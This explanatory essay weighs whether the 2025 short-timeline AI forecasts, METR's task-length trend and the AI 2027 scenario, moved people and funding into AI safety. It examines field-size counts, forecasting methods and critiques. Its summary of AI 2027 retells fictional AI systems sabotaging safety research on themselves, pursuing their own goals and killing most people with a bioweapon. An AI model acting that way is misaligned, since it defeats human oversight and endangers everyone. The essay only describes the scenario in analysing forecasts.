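# Did the short-timeline forecasts of 2025 move people and money into AI safety?

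## The forecasts, the model releases and the size of the safety field

AI safety is work meant to reduce severe risks from artificial intelligence, such as the loss of human control over very capable systems or their use in large-scale attacks. Some people in the field run experiments on AI models, some write policy, and others run the organisations that employ them. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked in the field full time in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025.

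How urgent AI safety work seems depends partly on when one expects very capable AI to arrive. People in the field call these forecasts timelines, and call them short when the expected date is within about five years. They are usually forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work, though definitions vary.

In spring 2025, two forecasts that pointed to short timelines reached a wide audience. On 19 March, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a paper which found that the length of task AI agents can finish by themselves had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR measured length by the time a skilled person would need. On 3 April, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a dated story in which AI systems overtake every human at every task during 2027. They later added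 a note saying that 2027 was their modal (most likely) year for AGI, and that their median years, by which they gave AGI an even chance of having arrived, were somewhat later.

The question is whether these forecasts brought people and money into AI safety that would otherwise have stayed away. Interest in safety work rose in 2025, but AI companies released several much stronger models in the same months, and funders and training programmes opened more places. Either of these could have produced a similar rise.

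### Attention, applications and moves

Attention can rise without more applications, and applications can rise without more moves into AI safety, but people who argue about this question often treat the three as one. Attention means watching, reading and talking. An application is a request for a job, a grant or a place on a course. A move is a person starting paid or full-time safety work.

The strongest figures on the forecasts' influence measure attention. Floyd's *We're not ready for superintelligence* (2025), a YouTube video made for 80,000 Hours and released on 9 July 2025, retold the AI 2027 scenario. 80,000 Hours announced the video to a newsletter list of over 500,000 and, in *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025), recommended it to anyone thinking about a career in reducing AI risk. The makers had hoped for 15,000 to 50,000 views. In a review that December, 80,000 Hours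 (2025) reported 8.9 million views, 1.4 million hours of watching and about 197,000 new subscribers, at a total cost of roughly $160,000. The video later passed 10 million views, by 80,000 Hours' count.

According to the same review, the team has no good data on who is watching or whether the video changes anyone's behaviour, and a staff member told a commenter that this was the team's biggest open question. The average viewer left after 29% of the video, a little under ten minutes. 80,000 Hours estimates that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. The 1.4 million hours watched would then equal anywhere from about 4,700 to about 470,000 hours of reading, a range consistent with nearly any view of the video's effect.

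Applications take more effort than a click, so they are better evidence of intent. They still overstate how many people move into AI safety, because one person can apply to several programmes and most programmes have few places. 80,000 Hours reports that one round of a policy fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, drew thousands of applications, while a vacancy for someone to help run the fellowship drew only a few qualified candidates. Employers struggle to fill some safety jobs even when hundreds of people apply. Applications can therefore double while the number of people working in the field barely changes.

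Even a count of people who moved into AI safety would not show why they moved. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people, and 80,000 Hours says that nearly 1,000 of them now hold full-time safety roles. 80,000 Hours assumes the courses made each of those people around 10% more likely to join the field, and so credits the courses with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is illustrative rather than measured, but a discount of this kind is appropriate, because someone who watched the July video and took a safety job in the autumn may have been moving towards the field since 2023.

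The timing of funding needs similar care, because a funder can become more worried, invite proposals and pay out grants at quite different times, and only paying out the grants puts anyone to work.

### Releases and forecasts by date

The timing of events limits which explanations are possible, and the forecasts kept changing after April 2025. AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, now forecasts an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. When the scenario appeared, Lifland's median for a similar, slightly more demanding milestone was 2030. By the turn of the year the group's dates were later, at late 2029 for Kokotajlo and early 2032 for Lifland. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) they moved earlier, to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland.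 In August 2026 the group shortened its timelines slightly once more and judged that real progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the speed in the scenario.

| Date | Model release | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | |
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI releases the full o1 | |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announces o3 | |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | |
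| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet | |
| 19 March 2025 | | METR publishes its paper on task length |
| 3 April 2025 | | *AI 2027* appears |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI releases o3 to the public | |
| 9 July 2025 | | Floyd's video on the scenario |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 | |
| 24 November 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5 | |
| 31 December 2025 | | The scenario's authors publish a new timelines model, with later dates |
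| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 | |
| April 2026 | | AI Futures Project moves its dates about a year and a half earlier |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, in internal use since 24 February | |
| August 2026 | | AI Futures Project moves its dates slightly earlier |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI begins a limited rollout of GPT-6 Astra | |
| 22 September 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 | |
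| 30 September 2026 | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access | |

Both spring forecasts came out in the 51 days between the releases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. People who applied to a safety programme in May 2025 did so after all four events, and after the January release of DeepSeek's R1, which made front pages well outside the technology press. Monthly totals cannot separate the effects of these events. The effect of the July video looks easier to isolate, because the video came four weeks before GPT-5 and no other model in the table was released near it. However, the table lists only the best-known releases, so a gap in it does not prove that nothing else came out. Some events in the table also influenced others. AI Futures Project changed its forecast dates in April 2026 partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo.

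### McAleese's count of the field

The usual figure for the size of the field comes from one person's spreadsheets. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated in September 2025 that about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time people make one) worked on AI safety, 600 of them in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. His earlier estimate, in McAleese (2022), *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, was about 400, with 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

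An exponential curve best fits his figures for technical work, with the number of organisations growing by 24% a year and the number of staff by 21%. The curve stays fairly flat from 2010 until about 2020, then climbs. Non-technical work (policy, governance and advocacy) speeds up around 2023, although a straight line still fits the whole period well. He puts its growth at about 30% a year, which can only be a rough average because a straight line doesn't grow by a constant percentage. He also checked Google Scholar, where 45 researchers used the tag "AI governance" in 2022 and over 300 did in 2025.

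McAleese built the lists by searching the web, with help from Gemini Deep Research, Google's AI research tool, and then visiting the organisations' sites. The technical list has 70 organisations, 67 of them still active. For staff numbers, he looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published research, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess". Readers soon found errors. One noticed that Apart Research appeared twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other, and McAleese corrected it.

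A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley raised a more basic objection in the comments. He pointed out that the lists count only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which leaves out many academics who do the same work under another name. He added that many Chinese groups were missing, and that his own centre had about 18 technical staff where the spreadsheet had 10. McAleese agreed with the main point. The lists also overcount in places. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is listed with 25 people, but one of its members guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks of very advanced AI.

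One commenter noted that McAleese's estimate for 2016 had risen from under 50 technical researchers in the old post to over 100 in the new one. If he always finds people years after they start, the commenter argued, the 2025 total is probably too low by 50–100%. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from a change of method. But the BlueDot figure also suggests an undercount. If nearly 1,000 of its former students hold full-time safety roles and the whole field had 1,100 people, then BlueDot trained almost everyone in it, which is hard to believe. More likely, the two numbers are based on different definitions of a safety role, and the field is larger than the spreadsheets suggest.

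For the question of what moved people in 2025, though, the change of method matters more than the total. The 2022 post assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily to its present size. The 2025 post assumes that every organisation has always had its present staff. Written out, the number of people in year $t$ is

$$N(t) = \sum_{i:\, f_i \le t < c_i} s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the estimated staff of organisation $i$ today, $f_i$ the year of its founding and $c_i$ the year it closed, if it did. No hiring date enters the formula. The curve rises when somebody founds an organisation and falls when one shuts. Google DeepMind's 30 safety staff therefore appear in 2010, the year the company began, and McAleese accepted that this is too high. Someone who read *AI 2027* in April 2025, left a software job in June and joined METR in August would appear as growth in 2023, because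 METR's founding year is 2023.

In McAleese's technical table, organisations founded in 2023 account for 136 people, those founded in 2024 for 83, and those founded in 2025 for 24. Growth appears to collapse in the year the forecasts came out, but the 2025 count is incomplete. When a commenter wondered whether growth was levelling off, McAleese answered that it was only September, so the list lacked organisations still to be founded that year. New organisations are also small and hard to find. The low 2025 total is therefore not evidence about whether the forecasts drew people into the field, and a sharp rise would not have been either.

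The same table shows that some of the apparent growth since 2022 comes from using a longer list of organisations. The new list has 386 technical staff at organisations founded by 2022, while he estimated 300 at the time. Growth to today's 604 active staff is about 16% a year from 386, or about 26% from 300. The true rate for these organisations is probably between the two, because 386 is too high a figure for 2022, being based on today's staff, and 300 is too low because the old list was shorter.

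Governments account for much of the growth on the non-technical side of the field after 2022. Of the roughly 184 people at organisations founded in 2023 and 2024, 85 work at the European AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute or the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Governments set up all three before the forecasts of spring 2025.

No 2026 edition of the count seems to exist, and a 2026 guide from 80,000 Hours still takes its total for the field from McAleese. The closest to a new estimate is Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column of 18 March that covers only the AI companies. Olson estimated that the people there who focus on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. A summary of the column gives her figure as about 373 at four companies, some 200 of them at OpenAI. McAleese counts 25 people at OpenAI, 15 technical and 10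 in governance. The two OpenAI figures were produced half a year apart, and a gap that large has more to do with who counts as safety staff than with hiring.

Conference papers provide a yearly count that does not depend on founding dates. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified accepted papers at machine-learning and AI-ethics conferences and found 34 on safety in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers), 160 in 2023 (1.5%), 580 in 2024 (4.0%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The 2025 count amounts to two papers for each technical worker on McAleese's list, and papers usually have several authors, so the classification is probably generous and a lot of safety research probably happens outside the listed organisations.

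Papers appear months after the decision to do the work, because experiments, writing and review take time, so little of the 2025 total can be a result of a forecast published in March or April of that year. The share rose by 2.5 percentage points in 2024 and by 2.4 in 2025, and the break in the series, between 2023 and 2024, came before either forecast was published.

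## How AI 2027 and METR's trend were made, and how far they rest on model releases

METR's trend and the AI 2027 scenario came out two weeks apart but were made in nearly opposite ways. METR tested existing models and drew a line through the results. AI 2027 started from a judgement about where AI was heading, turned it into a story, and adopted METR's line as supporting evidence when it appeared. What either forecast could add to the model releases themselves depends on how it was made.

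### How METR measures a time horizon

Most benchmarks are fixed sets of test problems, and new models solve nearly all the problems within a few years, so these benchmarks can't compare a model from 2019 with one from 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) avoids this limitation by measuring a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it.

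METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest around 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick the shell script from four file names. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples alone. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

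Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, then did the tasks while being timed. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than an ordinary average. METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no usable human times.

Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. Models nearly always succeed at tasks of a few seconds and mostly fail at tasks of many hours, so the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

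$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

The left side is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. It measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model can work by itself. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

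The last step is to plot each model's horizon against the date its developer announced it. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time. GPT-2, from 2019, has a horizon of two seconds. The paper first gave a doubling time of 212 days. A later version, which includes o3 with a horizon of 110 minutes, gives 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon, because tasks that happen to be easy for AI will raise every model's horizon together and leave the slope much the same.

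They also calculated 80% horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. These are four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but double at almost the same rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimates that if a model can do a task half the time now, a model 14 months later should do it 80% of the time.

In January 2026 METR recalculated its trend using a larger set of 228 tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives several doubling times, depending on which models are included in the fit.

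| Estimate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, original paper as revised | 2019 to 2025 | 207 days (about 7 months) |
| METR, January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (about 6.5 months) |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days (about 4.3 months) |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days (about 3 months) |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | pace at the time | 4 months (Kokotajlo), 4.5 months (Lifland) |

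Some of the acceleration comes from METR changing the tasks. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones. The new tasks cut the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper without any new model. But even on the old tasks, the doubling time for models since 2024 was 109 days, so a good part of the acceleration was there before METR changed the tasks.

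The recent speed-up may not last. METR's researchers said in 2025 that it might come from training models specifically to act as agents, and that this could be a one-time gain. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the pace will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

### From one hour to one month

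Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. They chose a month partly because new employees take about that long to become useful, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to pick up context on the job as a person does.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes on METR's current tasks. The number of doublings from there to 167 hours is

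$$\log_2\left(\frac{167}{1}\right) \approx 7.4$$

At seven months each, 7.4 doublings take 52 months and end around the middle of 2029. At four months each, they take 30 months and end around August 2027. At the 89-day rate, they end in December 2026. The paper's central estimate was also mid-2029. Kwa and colleagues noted that the trend of 2024 and 2025 alone would bring the date forward to 2027 or even late 2026, but they had little confidence in that trend because it rested on seven models.

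Reaching an 80% success rate takes roughly two more doublings, which moves the mid-2029 date to the second half of 2030 and the August 2027 date to spring 2028.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out a year later, in February 2026. By then, a seven-month doubling time would have produced a horizon of about three hours, and a four-month doubling time would have produced one of about seven hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, or 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks that METR has made public. The lower figure almost exactly matches the four-month pace. The seven-month pace looks too slow by either figure, at least for that year.

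### How the group wrote the scenario

The 2027 date in the scenario's title was chosen before METR published its graph. In the podcast interview AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said he wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the project. The date in the draft was roughly Kokotajlo's median at the time. Kokotajlo thought that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, which require a system to notice its own mistakes and change course. Companies had done little training for this, and he expected that a few more factors of ten might be enough. He also couldn't think of a benchmark that models would fail to master by 2026 or 2027.

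That reasoning was based on the models of 2024 and a guess about what more training would fix. It didn't use METR's trend, which METR hadn't published yet.

Larsen, who had founded an AI policy group, joined in mid-2024. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, worked part time on the forecasts of computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. The team wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025. When they reached the end, they discarded the draft and repeated the process. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants role-play a crisis, and collected comments from more than 100 people.

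Lifland told AXRP that the forecasts of computing power came early and went into the story, whereas the supplement on timelines came late. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, and the group made few changes, so the supplement mainly explained the date already in the story.

The supplement did use METR's results, which Lifland considered the most useful evidence for extrapolation despite many flaws. It predicted how time horizons would grow, chose a horizon at which AI could take over all of an AI company's coding, and estimated when AI would reach it. In a separate forecast, the authors thought getting from there to AI that beats humans at everything could take months or a year. Lifland's median for AGI moved from the mid-2030s a year before publication to around 2031 after this work.

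The two forecasts are not independent evidence. Nikola Jurkovic co-wrote METR's paper and worked on the scenario's timelines supplement, and METR thanked Lifland and Dean in its acknowledgements for comments on drafts. Readers in April 2025 who thought two separate groups had reached the same alarming conclusion were partly counting the same measurements and people twice.

### What AI 2027 predicted

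The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents begin in mid-2025 as unreliable assistants. By early 2026 its models are good enough at coding to make its algorithmic progress 50% faster, and by late 2026 the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil. In early 2027 China steals the company's best model, which makes both countries more reluctant to slow down. During that year the AI systems take over coding, then all AI research, and finally surpass every human at every cognitive task.

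People inside the company notice signs that the AI is sabotaging research into its own safety. Someone quits and leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. The story then has two endings. In one, the race continues, the AI systems pursue their own goals while running nearly everything, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, switches to a safer way of building AI, and keeps control. Lifland said he and his co-authors tried to write a more robust happy ending, with a longer slowdown, but couldn't make the international politics believable.

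*AI 2027* presents its forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than what follows, because that part relies heavily on straight-line extrapolation of computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 on, the story depends on AI speeding up AI research, which nobody had observed at anything like that scale. *AI 2027* calls its pace for that year roughly a median guess and allows that progress could be five times slower or faster.

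AI 2027 is named for a modal year, which can be earlier than the median. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other single year, and gives the years after 2030 a combined 60% has a modal year of 2027 but a median after 2030. Lifland's position at publication was something like this. Kokotajlo's median was close to 2027 when the writing began and had moved later by the time the scenario came out. So no author was claiming that superhuman AI would probably arrive by the end of 2027, though a reader who knew only the title could easily think so.

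### The dispute over the timelines model

The most thorough attack on the supplement came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, went through the code and objected above all to one of the growth curves in it. Lifland had put 45% on exponential growth in horizons, 45% on something faster, and 10% on something slower. In the faster case, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 4.5 months. The time needed for $n$ doublings is then

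$$4.5\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{\,n-1}) = 45\,(1 - 0.9^{\,n}) \text{ months}$$

The total stays below 45 months for any $n$. The horizon therefore becomes infinite less than four years after the starting date, and the formula gives meaningless numbers for later dates. Because infinitely many doublings fit into the 45 months, the starting horizon hardly matters. When a Reddit user started the simulation from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely date for superhuman coders was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

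If this objection is right, and the curve gives nearly the same date for a model with a horizon of nanoseconds as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the date comes from the assumed 10% and 4.5 months. On this branch of the model, the abilities of the latest AI systems affect the date only through the estimate of how fast they are improving.

Lifland's main defence is that growth in AI's time horizon must become faster than exponential at some stage if AI eventually does better than the best humans at tasks of every length. Its time horizon would then be infinite, and no exponential curve reaches infinity in finite time. He adds that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks probably takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks. titotal doubted the supplement's similar claim that one-year tasks need few skills beyond those for one-week tasks, arguing that AI models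 learn from examples and that there are far more examples of short tasks.

The end-point argument is reasonable, but it doesn't favour 2027, because it would hold equally well if growth turned faster than exponential in 2045. Lifland accepts much of this. He told AXRP that the method's two biggest limits are the difficulty of setting the curve's shape and the wide disagreement about what horizon full automation of coding requires. In the supplement he put that horizon at ten years and Jurkovic put it at a month and a half, a gap of 6.3 doublings, or more than two years at four months per doubling.

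titotal won some smaller points. The supplement had argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training, and that this favoured faster growth. titotal showed that it would make past growth look faster than it really was, and Lifland agreed to delete the argument. He and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for the mistakes but held that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility, with a probability of roughly 25–40% in their updated model.

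Other readers disagreed about how much a forecast needs data behind every assumption. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of titotal's objections but finds titotal too strict, in several places, in requiring every curve to match past data. *The practical value of flawed models* defends using such models, even though its author had set the probability of the faster curve to about zero when first trying the code.

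### The dispute over METR's graph

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, doubted that human working time, the scale METR's graph uses, is a sensible measure of how difficult a task is for AI. In a 2026 critique, Nathan Witkin questioned METR's figures for how long the tasks take people.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, tested METR's time-horizon scale in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They dropped the assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of the time they take humans rises, and instead estimated the shape of the relationship from METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. It was close to a straight line except between about two and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Longer tasks in that range are hardly any harder for AI, so raising the horizon from three minutes to 30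 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

By METR's current figures, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is 4.1 doublings, about three of which lie in the flat stretch. The graph therefore probably exaggerates how much AI improved between early 2023 and early 2025, the period that made the trend look alarming when METR published it. The growth since then lies outside the flat stretch, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

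The human times are a weaker point. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems in METR's own code than the people who maintain it. METR accepts this and says its horizons apply to newcomers, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project. If every task length were ten times too long, the line would shift by 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at the slow pace and 13 at the fast one, but the doubling time would stay the same. It is harder to rule out an error that grows with task length, which would change the doubling time too. Only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more have measured human times. The others have estimates, and METR found that one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of four.

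The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic tests of success. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, although the trend over time was similar. Performance fell substantially when METR later had results judged as a whole instead of by automatic tests. An AI with a 12-hour horizon could therefore still fail at many ordinary half-day jobs.

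By 2026 the main difficulty was that strong models failed very few of METR's tasks. METR called even its enlarged task set, which has no task longer than 30 hours, nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). With so few failures, the fitted curve depends on odd details, such as whether a strong model fails an easy task. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, the better results lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine, because the curve could then drop more steeply. In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

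On 8 May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its graph and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It is the last model on the graph. Researchers who extend the trend now have to leave out the strongest systems. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), for example, projects horizons out to a 2,000-hour working year but drops every model above 16 hours from the fit. So the graph can no longer show whether later releases are ahead of or behind the trend.

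### What moved the authors' dates

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, have revised their dates repeatedly since its publication, for different reasons. Lifland wrote in June 2025 that his timelines had already lengthened a bit after an update to the timelines model, and Kokotajlo's median also moved later during 2025.

The later forecast dates of December 2025 came with a new model of AI progress, which AI Futures Project announced on 31 December as a significant improvement on the old one. Four weeks later, it published a post to correct misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed. The new model still used METR's horizons, but it tied their growth to computing power and better algorithms instead of the calendar. This matters for long-run forecasts because Lifland expects spending and hiring to slow within a few years if AI hasn't automated much research by then. The group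 estimated that horizons were currently doubling every 5.5 months, slower than the 4.5 months in the original supplement.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project cited METR's new task set and new measurements of Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which pointed to faster growth. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought necessary for an Automated Coder from three years to one, at 80% reliability, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a plain exponential trend, that change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new four-month doubling time. His date moved by roughly a year and a half, so a noticeable part of the revision came from his opinion of one model. The group also cited the annualised revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

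By August, AI Futures Project wanted to depend less on METR, because it was unclear which horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, and people disagreed strongly about the curve's shape, which could lead to very different dates. It added two methods, one based on the revenue of the leading AI company and one on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus one. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder around May 2028.

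All three methods gave similar dates, which encouraged the authors, though they admitted they might have leaned towards numbers that confirmed their views. The uplift figures are unreliable. One source was a pair of surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which the typical answer rose from 1.25 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4 times with Mythos Preview. The earlier survey covered heavy users of Claude Code, and employees probably overrate their own company's product. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

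### What the forecasts added to the releases

METR's graph largely summarizes model releases. Each point is a model that a company built, so the graph doesn't change when companies release nothing. METR contributed a common unit, which lets a newcomer compare GPT-4 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet without using either, and a slope, which gives the rate of improvement. Even METR's staff revise their expectations as new models arrive. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee says that forecasts made a month earlier, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, already felt much too conservative.

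AI 2027 depends on releases less directly. No measurement implies the theft of the model, the leaked memo, the vote, or the claim that AI could go from automating code to surpassing every expert within a year. Readers who were frightened by the ending were responding to something that no release had shown, though those who found the scenario convincing because of METR's trend were responding mostly to models that anyone could try.

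On 19 December 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, had a time horizon of almost five hours, the longest it had measured. Although this result pointed towards shorter timelines, AI 2027's authors moved their forecast dates later twelve days afterwards.

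## The case that forecasts moved people

Trying a new model shows people what AI can do today, but career decisions also depend on how soon AI will be able to do much more. Someone who was impressed by GPT-4 in 2023 could still sensibly start a five-year doctorate, whereas someone who expects AGI within four years probably shouldn't. The case for forecasts is that they give a date, which can lead people to change their plans when trying every new model hasn't.

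### What a date does to a career plan

A short calculation shows how this could work. It is only an illustration, with made-up productivity figures.

Suppose that safety work is useful until some event, such as the arrival of AGI, and that this event is equally likely in every year that it hasn't yet happened, at a rate $h$. The chance that the useful period is still open after $t$ years is then $e^{-ht}$. A person who trains for $d$ years and afterwards works with productivity $g$ can expect this much useful work in total:

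$$\int_d^\infty g\,e^{-ht}\,dt = \frac{g\,e^{-hd}}{h}$$

One unit is a year of work at productivity 1. The median date of the event is $\ln 2 / h$ years away, so a nearer median means a higher $h$.

Now take someone choosing between a one-year fellowship, which leads to work at $g = 1$, and a five-year doctorate, which leads to work at $g = 1.5$. The doctorate is the better plan if

$$1.5\,e^{-5h} > e^{-h}, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad h < \frac{\ln 1.5}{4} \approx 0.101$$

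A rate of 0.101 corresponds to a median of 6.8 years.

| Median | Yearly rate $h$ | Value of the fellowship | Value of the doctorate | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 0.046 | 20.7 | 25.8 | Doctorate |
| 10 years | 0.069 | 13.5 | 15.3 | Doctorate |
| 6.8 years | 0.101 | 8.9 | 8.9 | Equal |
| 4 years | 0.173 | 4.9 | 3.6 | Fellowship |
| 2 years | 0.347 | 2.0 | 0.8 | Fellowship |

Someone whose median moves from 15 years to 10 should still do the doctorate, even though it is now worth about 40% less. If the median moves to four years, the fellowship is worth a third more than the doctorate. A forecast therefore gives people a reason to change plans only if it moves their expected date past the threshold, and a fairly small change can do that once they are close to it.

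By this reckoning, AI 2027 gave readers only a slight push toward the fellowship if they read it as intended. Lifland's median for AGI was around 2031, about six years away at publication, which makes the fellowship worth 6% more than the doctorate. But a reader who took the title for a median would have expected AGI in about two years, which makes the fellowship worth 2.7 times as much. If the scenario did send people into quick routes rather than slow ones, the misunderstanding may have influenced them more than the forecast did.

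METR's announcement of 19 March 2025 has a similar problem: two versions of it give different dates. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) extrapolates the trend to predict that "in under five years" agents will be able to do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. The version that West (2025), one of the paper's authors, posted to the Effective Altruism Forum that day gives "under a decade". Neither forecast is about AGI, but a reader who treated them as AGI dates would do the fellowship after reading the first version and might well do the doctorate after reading the second.

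The 6.8-year threshold is much less certain than the reasoning behind it. If a doctorate doubles a person's productivity, the threshold drops to four years, and if it adds only a quarter, the threshold rises to 12.4 years. The assumption of a constant yearly rate also matters, because it gives someone with a ten-year median a one-in-four chance of having more than 20 years, and the doctorate is worthwhile in those long futures. Someone who was certain of the date would need it to be more than 13 years away for the doctorate to be the better choice, so a move from 15 years to 10 would reverse that person's decision. The calculation also gives no value to the five years of study, which makes the doctorate look worse than it is, since many doctoral students publish safety research.

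80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) advises readers to ask whether what they are doing fits their best-guess timelines, and whether to favour work that produces results sooner.

### How many people the forecasts reached

A forecast can only change the plans of people who hear it, and in 2025 a very large number did. AI Futures Project reports about a million unique visitors to the AI 2027 website. The 80,000 Hours video had 8.9 million views by December and cost about 11 cents per hour watched. People watched it for 1.4 million hours in under six months, 2.4 times the roughly 579,000 hours that 80,000 Hours estimates people spent on everything it produced, including its podcast, in all of 2024.

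The scenario's audience included some powerful people. According to an 80,000 Hours newsletter, JD Vance, the US vice president, has claimed to have read it. The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo about it.

With an audience this big, even a tiny response would matter. If one view in 100,000 led to a move into safety work, the video would have produced 89 moves, equal to 8% of the 1,100 people in McAleese's count, at about $1,800 each. At one in a million, it would have produced nine. Nobody can say which rate is closer to the truth. Career changes are among the video programme's stated aims, but 80,000 Hours hadn't yet decided in mid-2025 which metrics to prioritise for the programme, and that December the makers still had no measure of the video's effect.

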